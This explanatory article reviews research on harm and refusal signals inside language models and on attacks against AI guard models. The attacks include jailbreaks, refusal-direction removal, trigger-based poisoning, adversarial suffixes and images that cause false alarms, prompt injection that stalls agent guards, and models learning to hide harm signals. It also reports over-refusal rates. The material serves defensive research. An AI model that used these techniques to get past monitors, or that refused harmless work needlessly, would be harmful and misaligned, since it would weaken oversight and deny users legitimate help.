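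The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. On one group of jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard recognised 75% of the requests as harmful and missed the rest, while Llama Guard 3 recognised only 17.8%. That gap was unusually wide. Over the full range of jailbreaks, Latent Guard was comparable or better, according to the published abstract. It also did well at recognising harmless requests that the chat model had wrongly refused. The harm signal remained largely unchanged when the researchers retrained models to accept harmful requests, so Latent Guard could keep working after the models stopped refusing.

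In Weng and colleagues' results, however, wrongly refused requests had higher harm scores on average than harmless requests that the models answered, though lower scores than typical harmful ones. Some needless refusals may therefore start with a harm signal that is too high, and a monitor that reads only that signal could make the same mistake.

Their own defence, Sentinel, reads both signals before the model replies, then adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. They tested it on eight models, using jailbreaks that had already succeeded and harmless requests that the models had already refused, which is why both rates are so high without a defence.

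| Defence | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6% | 92.5% |
| Safety reminder on every request | 30.5% | 85.2% |
| Sentinel, harm signal only | 39.9% | 74.3% |
| Sentinel, refusal signal only | 37.2% | 67.5% |
| Sentinel, both signals | 35.2% | 55.7% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped the most jailbreaks, but it is a separate filter that can only block requests, so it cannot make the chat model answer a harmless request that the model refuses. Sentinel let through more jailbreaks but prevented many more needless refusals. It made the models refuse only 0.13% of the ordinary harmless requests they had answered without a defence.

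### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues' method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), changes the model instead of monitoring it. It retrains the model so that harmful requests raise both signals. For each harmful request, the training applies a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

Here *a* is the strength of the harm signal at the end of the instruction, *b* is the strength of the refusal signal after the closing markers, and *m* is the level that both should reach. If *m* were 0.5, a harmful request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, and training would raise the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any signal above zero.

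The same kind of penalty covers the first 32 tokens of the reply, in case the harm only becomes apparent there. The training also includes examples of refusals and keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The link between the harmfulness and refusal signals comes from raising both on the same requests. Nothing in the formula makes one trigger the other. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions became more alike in the layers HARC targeted.

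| Average result | Llama 3.1 8B, original | With HARC | Qwen 2.5 7B, original | With HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success of four types of jailbreak | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 10.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Harmless requests refused, CoCoNot | 7.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| Score on five tests of ability | 66.8 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 71.7 |

HARC's main advantage is its low rate of needless refusals. Another method, RepBend, cut jailbreak success further, to 7.8% on Llama and 1.9% on Qwen, but it made Llama refuse 88% of the harmless XSTest requests and Qwen refuse all of them. Ordinary training on refusals, with the same data as HARC, made Llama refuse 24% of the harmless requests and left jailbreak success at 15.7%.

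HARC was much less effective against one of the four types of jailbreak, whose success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on Llama and from 42% to 34% on Qwen. These prompts barely raised either signal in the original models. HARC strengthens a signal that is already there, so it has little effect when the model internally represents a request as harmless. The drop for this type of jailbreak was larger on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, from 69% to 24%.

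### From layer to layer

The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Chua and colleagues found that the two directions were most alike around layer 12 and diverged most in layers 20 to 28. Researchers who study a single layer could therefore find one shared signal or two separate ones, depending on the layer.

Weng and colleagues found that harmfulness was easiest to read early in the network, from the attention components, which move information between tokens. The strongest push towards refusal came late, from the MLPs, which process each token separately. Altering the early attention components changed the refusal signal, and restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change. This suggests that information about harm affects refusal partly through the later MLPs.

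Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, measured the harm score at every layer, using a separate direction for each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score stayed near zero for about the first eight layers, then rose steadily for harmful requests and stayed flat or wavered for harmless ones. This is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that harm is readable in early layers, because even a small signal can separate two groups well. Mohammad and Bayazıt also offer a mathematical argument for the rise, but they assume that harmful requests score higher in later layers, which is most of what the argument is meant to explain.

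The rise is still useful for detection. Their detector, HERALD, uses seven features of the curve, such as its final height and how steadily it rises. Averaged over eight sets of prompts, HERALD's F1 score was 2.8 to 4.6 points higher than that of the better of two simpler detectors that also used the chat model's activations. F1 is scored out of 100 and falls with both missed dangers and false alarms.

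The comparison with guard models was less clear. On a set of jailbreaks, HERALD scored 98.4 with the chat model OLMo2, against 96.9 for the best of four guard models. Mohammad and Bayazıt write that HERALD beat all four with every chat model they tried, but their table shows scores of 92.1 to 95.8 with the other three chat models, below the best guard model. The detector in *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) also combines signals from several layers, and it outperformed open guard models with 250 times fewer trainable parameters.

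### What else a direction might track

A direction captures whatever differs between the two sets of examples, and harmfulness may be only part of that. Chua and colleagues took their harmful requests from one public collection and their harmless ones from another. If one collection had more commands and the other more open questions, the direction would partly reflect grammar. Researchers could reduce this problem with closely matched pairs, such as a request for help forging a passport and one for help renewing it.

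Language affects the score, as the lower values for Swahili and Khmer show. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can also differ between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent, so a monitor built from examples of one danger might miss another. The refusal direction does not fully explain refusal, since Chua and colleagues found one group of successful jailbreaks in which the models complied even though the refusal signal was raised.

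Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to about 72 billion, as did Chua and colleagues, who did not test closed models because HARC needs access to a model's internals. The leading commercial models may represent harm and refusal differently.

### When the signal becomes a target

Anyone who can alter an open model's internals can interfere with these signals directly. Arditi and colleagues presented removing the refusal direction as a new kind of jailbreak. Chua and colleagues found that retraining on about 160 harmful examples undid HARC. They think HARC may be easier to undo than broader methods because it changes little of the model, which also preserves the model's abilities.

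Attackers who can only send prompts have fewer options, but they could still look for wording that keeps the harm signal low. Chua and colleagues did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it worked. Latent Guard's resistance to malicious retraining is also only partly reassuring, because the retraining was designed to make the models comply, which did not require hiding the harm signal.

Developers could damage the signal by accident. If they trained a model until its harm detector stopped flagging harm, the model might learn to give harmful answers without producing the signal instead of learning to avoid such answers. To guard against this, they could keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for checks.

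## How are AI content filters made to misjudge, and what protects them?

An attacker can make an AI content filter misjudge by adding text to a request, altering an image, or corrupting the filter's training examples. Operators can protect a filter by controlling who can change these inputs, checking doubtful cases twice, and using exact rules for dangers they can define precisely. Researchers have mostly studied how attackers make filters miss harmful content. They have paid less attention to false alarms, which can shut legitimate users out of a service.

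### From a request to a verdict

Unlike Latent Guard, a guard model reads the text of the request or answer and compares it with a *taxonomy*, a written list of forbidden categories. It returns "safe" or "unsafe", often with the category. Some guards also protect *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as email or a web browser. These guards check each *tool call*, the command that sends an email or clicks a button, before it takes effect.

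The taxonomy sets the boundary, as the 10-bar limit does for the tank, but no gauge can measure a request against it, so the guard has to learn the boundary from labelled examples. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 13 categories of harm and one for harmless text. Three language models from different companies labelled each example, and the researchers kept it only if at least two models gave it the same label. This removed 4.8% of the examples they had generated about finance, medicine and law. The remaining labels are more consistent, but the guard is trained on fewer of the ambiguous cases near the boundary.

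Guards differ widely in where they draw the line between safe and unsafe content. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them without any attack designed to cause false alarms. On users' requests, PolyGuard-8B had one of the best balances, missing 9.6% of unsafe requests and flagging 9.1% of safe ones. Google's ShieldGemma models flagged far more safe content, while several versions of Meta's Llama Guard mainly erred by missing unsafe content. Three language models set the correct labels by majority vote, so some of these errors may be disagreements with those models.

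### A few words that block almost everything

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether an attacker could get harmless requests blocked. They used requests that Llama Guard 3 normally accepted, such as general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. When they added about 30 characters of text, the guard blocked over 97% of them.

For this result, the attacker needed the guard's parameters, which Meta publishes, and a way to insert text into other people's requests. Many programs put the user's words into a stored template before sending them to a chatbot. An attacker might alter that template through a software flaw, or trick users into downloading a malicious one. Someone with that much control could also break the program, but Zhang and colleagues argue that false alarms are harder to notice because the program still runs and the user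 sees only a refusal. They say losing access could do serious harm in healthcare and finance.

The attack was weaker when the attacker knew less. These results are for text added at the end of a request:

| What the attacker had | Target | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Answers to test queries | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Answers to test queries | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
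| Answers to test queries | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| Text prepared for Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Text prepared for Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are chat models that refuse requests themselves, so the added text may have triggered a refusal without making the request seem any more or less harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o does not normally work through a separate chain of reasoning before it answers.

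Two existing defences against jailbreaks did more harm than good. One makes random changes to the request before the guard reads it, and the other adds protective text. With either defence in place, the attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Even without an attack, the guards caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and blocked more than 10% of safe ones.

A simpler remedy is to inspect the template. The test from the first section, which restores the true input and changes nothing else, is easy to run here. An operator who notices a surge of refusals can resend the same requests without the template, and if the guard accepts them, the template is the cause. However, this test would be a poor way to release blocked requests automatically, because a template can also contain harmful instructions that the guard correctly blocked.

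### Poisoned examples

Zhang and colleagues also gave two ChatGPT models further training on poisoned examples. After 20 examples, GPT-3.5 refused 78% of harmless requests, but only when a trigger phrase was present, so the attacker needed access to both the training data and the user's requests. In a version without a trigger, ten examples made GPT-3.5 refuse 57%. GPT-4o was much more resistant, refusing 12.5% with the trigger and 2.3% in the version without one.

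These examples taught the models to refuse harmless requests but did not label those requests as harmful, so the training may have changed the models' refusal policy without moving the perceived boundary. A guard model outputs only a verdict, so training it to answer "unsafe" does move the boundary. Zhang and colleagues report poisoning results only for the two chat models, and a guard model might need more or fewer examples.

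The defences for training labels apply here too, especially recording where each example came from. A guard that has learned to raise false alarms is easier to notice than one that has learned to miss dangers, because the people it blocks can complain. If the trigger is in one customer's template, the complaints will come mostly from that customer's users, which gives the operator a place to start looking.

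### Harmless photographs that a guard rejects

An attacker may not need access to anyone's device. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, consider someone who slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. When other people download the photographs and use them in requests to an image editor or chatbot, the guard rejects those requests.

The researchers altered everyday images that Llama Guard 3 Vision had classified as safe. The guard then rejected the altered images in 78% to 84% of realistic requests. The attacker had to know the guard's parameters but not what users would ask about the image. Three other guards rejected images altered specifically for them in 70% to 86% of requests.

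The attacker could also choose the type of violation. Llama Guard 3 Vision placed the altered images in the chosen category, either violent crime or sex-related crime, about 80% of the time. If the service restricts accounts after repeated violations, a user might lose account access as well as having requests refused. Shi and colleagues also worry that frustrated users will switch off the filter, as some airline crews have done with terrain warnings, but they did not test how people react.

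Ordinary image processing gave little protection. With the smaller of two sizes of alteration, compression cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 71%, blurring cut it to 67% and smoothing to 61%. Switching to a different guard worked far better. Images prepared for one guard fooled the others less than 4% of the time, probably because each processes images differently. Shi and colleagues see this as useful to an attacker who wants to disrupt a competitor's service without affecting the attacker's own. An operator can also use this difference to make the attack much harder, by keeping the guard's parameters private or checking rejected images with a different guard.

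### When the guard does not answer

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that text planted in material an agent reads can make a guard that reasons before answering take up to 148 times as long. The agent's software then has to either allow the waiting action unchecked or block it, which lets the attacker stop the agent from working.

Zhou and colleagues tried both choices on ten online shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit on each check. The agent completed five tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed three when the software blocked actions that the guard had not checked in time, and six when the software allowed them. But in one of those six, ten checks timed out and the agent made a payment without a safety review. Ten tasks are too few to compare the completion rates closely, but the results show a trade-off between completing tasks and reviewing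 every action.

Neither choice suits every action. A chemical plant can usually shut down when a safety reading is missing, while an aircraft has to keep flying. An agent's software could likewise let it open another web page but hold a payment for a person's approval. The attacker could still cause delays, and a person who had to approve hundreds of held actions might stop reading them carefully.

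### What a guard can enforce

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives a mathematical account of what guards for agents can guarantee. In one example, an assistant sends emails and payments under three rules. It must not send personal information to an unapproved recipient, pay anyone more than a daily limit, or send anything after the user withdraws permission.

Software can enforce the payment limit exactly by adding up past payments and using a trusted clock. It can enforce the permission rule by recording whether the user has withdrawn permission. But to enforce the rule about personal information, something has to judge whether an email contains any.

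A guard usually makes such a judgement by giving each action a risk score and blocking those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more violations but blocks more normal use. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any share of violations missed, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks. A guard can get below that rate only with better information. Suppose a fifth of violations look exactly like a third of harmless actions. Blocking all the actions that look this way stops a third of normal use, while allowing them all misses a fifth of the violations.

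Developers can still set a guard's threshold with a guarantee on the share of violations it misses. They collect examples of violations, score them with the guard, and choose a threshold that would miss no more than a target share. If future violations come from the same mix as the examples, the average miss rate stays within the target. The guarantee does not limit how many harmless actions the guard blocks, so a guard that blocks everything would satisfy it.

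Ray's experiment used 23 AI models as guards. When the target was to miss at most 5% of violations, every model blocked everything, because the method needs at least 19 example violations for that target and each calibration had only 17 or 18. With a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

Longer tasks need more example violations. If a task has 20 actions and the developer wants at most a 10% chance of any violation getting through, the simplest method divides the 10% by 20. This allows a miss rate of 0.5% for each action, which takes at least 199 example violations. Ray also describes a way to calibrate on whole tasks, which avoids this division.

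An attacker who changes what the guard reads can break the guarantee. Ray's limit on the risk then becomes:

chance of an unsafe task ≤ δ + Hη

Here δ is the original target, *H* is the number of actions, and η is the most the attack can raise the miss rate for one action. For a single action with a 10% target, an attack that adds up to 4 percentage points raises the limit on the miss rate to 14%. The developer can bring the limit back to 10% by calibrating to a 6% target. But if the attack can add 20 points, no stricter target can bring the limit back to 10%.

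To measure the effect, Ray added one fixed text to what the guards read. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 guards and did not clearly change for the other three. An attacker who tried many texts might raise it further, so these figures cannot serve as the worst case in the formula.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 simulated tasks that contained attacks. Without a guard, 45 attacks succeeded. A strict guard reduced this to four, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a more lenient guard, which blocked 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded. In a repeat with 389 tasks, five attacks succeeded only when the strict guard was running, because a blocked action led the agent to act differently. A guard's error rates on fixed examples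 therefore do not fully predict how safe the whole system will be.

### A thousand harmless requests and ten harmful ones

Ray also tested Llama Guard 3. On a curated set of tool calls, it missed 15% of violations and blocked 9% of harmless actions. On a second set, it missed 46% of injected instructions (those an attacker plants in material that an agent reads) and blocked 10% of harmless requests. The table applies these rates to 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones.

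| Test set | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated violations | 8.5 | 1.5 | 90 | 9% |
| Injected instructions | 5.4 | 4.6 | 100 | 5% |

In both cases, more than nine in ten blocks would be mistakes. For half of its blocks to be correct, a guard that caught 85% of harmful requests could block at most 0.85% of harmless ones.

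The guard probably did worse on injected instructions because it checks for harmful content. An instruction to forward an email may contain nothing harmful and be a violation only because the user never asked for it.

The test sets were small. The curated set had 60 tool calls, and the second set had 35 injected instructions and 97 harmless requests. With so few injected instructions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 62%.

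False-alarm rates also depend heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless requests, or 1.8%. At that rate, it would block 18 of the 1,000 harmless requests in the example, rather than 90 or 100. Two other filters in the same test rejected one and three of the 1,805, but they stopped fewer attacks.

### Checking twice

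An operator can combine two guards to reduce mistakes, but the rule for combining them determines which kind of mistake is reduced. Suppose each guard misses 15% of harmful requests and blocks 9% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either guard can block a request, only about 2% of harmful requests get through, but 17% of harmless ones are blocked. If both must agree to block a request, fewer than 1% of harmless requests are blocked, but 28% of harmful ones get through.

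Requiring two guards to agree before blocking content would have stopped most of the altered photographs from causing false alarms, since few of them fooled a second guard. But it would also let an attacker get harmful content through by fooling either guard. Real guards often make the same mistakes, so both effects would be smaller in practice.

According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flagged exchange gets another check rather than a refusal. United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* puts the share of exchanges flagged at about 5.5%.

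*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. If the rate of second checks, about 5.5%, describes the same traffic, about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges get a second check and about 50 are refused. The previous version refused 0.38% and needed 23% more computing power, which limited its use.

Weaknesses in the first classifier still matter, because the better classifier never sees a harmful exchange that an attacker has kept from looking suspicious. In more than 1,700 hours of testing by people trying to defeat the system, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a miss rate, because an attack that succeeded on only some of the questions would not count.

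### False alarms in deployed systems

The 0.05% figure counts every refusal, including justified ones, so wrongful refusals make up at most that share of traffic. The figure is much lower than the 9% or 10% in Ray's tests partly because most real conversations are about subjects far from the boundary. A biologist or a security engineer may see many more refusals than the average user.

Anthropic's figures for its Fable 5 model show how much the choice of traffic matters. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% rate per exchange, because a session may contain many exchanges. If every session had 20 independent exchanges, a rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect about 1% of sessions, while 5% of sessions would correspond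 to about 0.26% of exchanges.

The safeguards affected graduate-level science questions far more often. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports independent tests in which Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of such questions, but only 56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers. If the 93% score covers only the questions Fable 5 answered, the safeguards stopped about 40% of the set.

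Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin resembles the extra distance that a vehicle's safety filter keeps from a wall. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only fairly safe material.

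The safety margin causes some harmless requests to be flagged, and Anthropic has both widened and narrowed it. After Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

In August, Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. This cut the number of biology requests diverted to a less capable model by about 85%.

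Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and risky research, but gave neither the original rate nor the number of harmful requests the new version misses. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement and how much from a smaller margin. Ray recommends publishing the miss rate and the false-block rate together, which would make this clear. A false alarm of this kind does less harm than a refusal, because the diverted user still gets an answer from the weaker model.

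### What physical systems have and AI monitors lack

Secure estimation for physical systems is guaranteed to work only if the sensors are independent, the model of the system is accurate, and no more than a limited number of sensors give false readings. A guard model usually meets none of these conditions.

A guard has few independent signals because it reads text that the attacker may have written. A second guard may interpret the same text differently, but, as with two distance sensors that rely on the same radio beacon, it adds no separate source of information.

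Reliable information from outside the text, such as where an instruction came from, can help. Ray built 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and wording, in which the instruction came from the user in one case and from untrusted material the agent had read in the other. A guard model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised action a higher risk score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion never distinguished the two cases. The agent's software has to record the source itself, because an attacker can write any claim about the source into the text.

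The system is also harder to model. Engineers can calculate a vehicle's stopping distance, but no comparable formula predicts what an agent will do after a guard blocks it. Ray describes two imaginary agents that behave identically without a guard and are equally easy to judge. After a block, one stops safely and the other attempts a new violation. Tests run without the guard could not distinguish them.

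Robots that learn their behaviour can have safety filters called *shields*. As Ray points out, shields depend on software being able to determine exactly whether a state is unsafe, and on a manageable model of how the system moves between states. But an agent's actions can contain any text, and deciding whether that text is harmful is itself uncertain.

Content filters also have no obvious equivalent to a limit on the number of false inputs. Assuming that at most three of eight sensors are false is useful because the other five must then be true. A web page is a single input, and its author may control every word. Ray instead limits how much text an attacker can add, but a small amount may be enough to change the verdict. Engineers can sometimes justify a limit on false sensors by protecting the wiring, but to justify a value for η, a developer would have to know the effect of every possible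 insertion of a given length.

### Rules that need no judgement

AI monitors can give much stronger guarantees when a rule depends on facts that software can check. The wording of an email cannot change how much money has already left an account, so an attacker who completely fools the guard model still cannot exceed an exact spending limit.

*BACGUARD* (2026) tests a guard built largely on such facts. The guard stops people from using a web application to reach data or functions they have no right to access. Fixed rules made 88% to 90% of its decisions, and a language model made the rest. In simulated traffic to three applications, it blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.22%, at 95% confidence, and real users may behave in ways the simulation did not include.

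In the test, the fixed rules stopped every attack that they could recognise from the request. They missed one case in which the application leaked data in its answer, but the language model caught it. Dividing the work this way limits the damage if the model is fooled, because most decisions don't depend on the model.

Even exact rules must be chosen carefully. A guard that acts before a payment cannot enforce "every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because the confirmation comes later and the payment may be impossible to reverse. A daily limit for each recipient does not limit the total loss if an attacker can persuade the agent to pay many recipients, so the user also needs an overall limit. But an attacker can exploit that limit too, by getting the agent to make enough small payments to use up the day's allowance, so that the software correctly blocks the user's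 own next payment.
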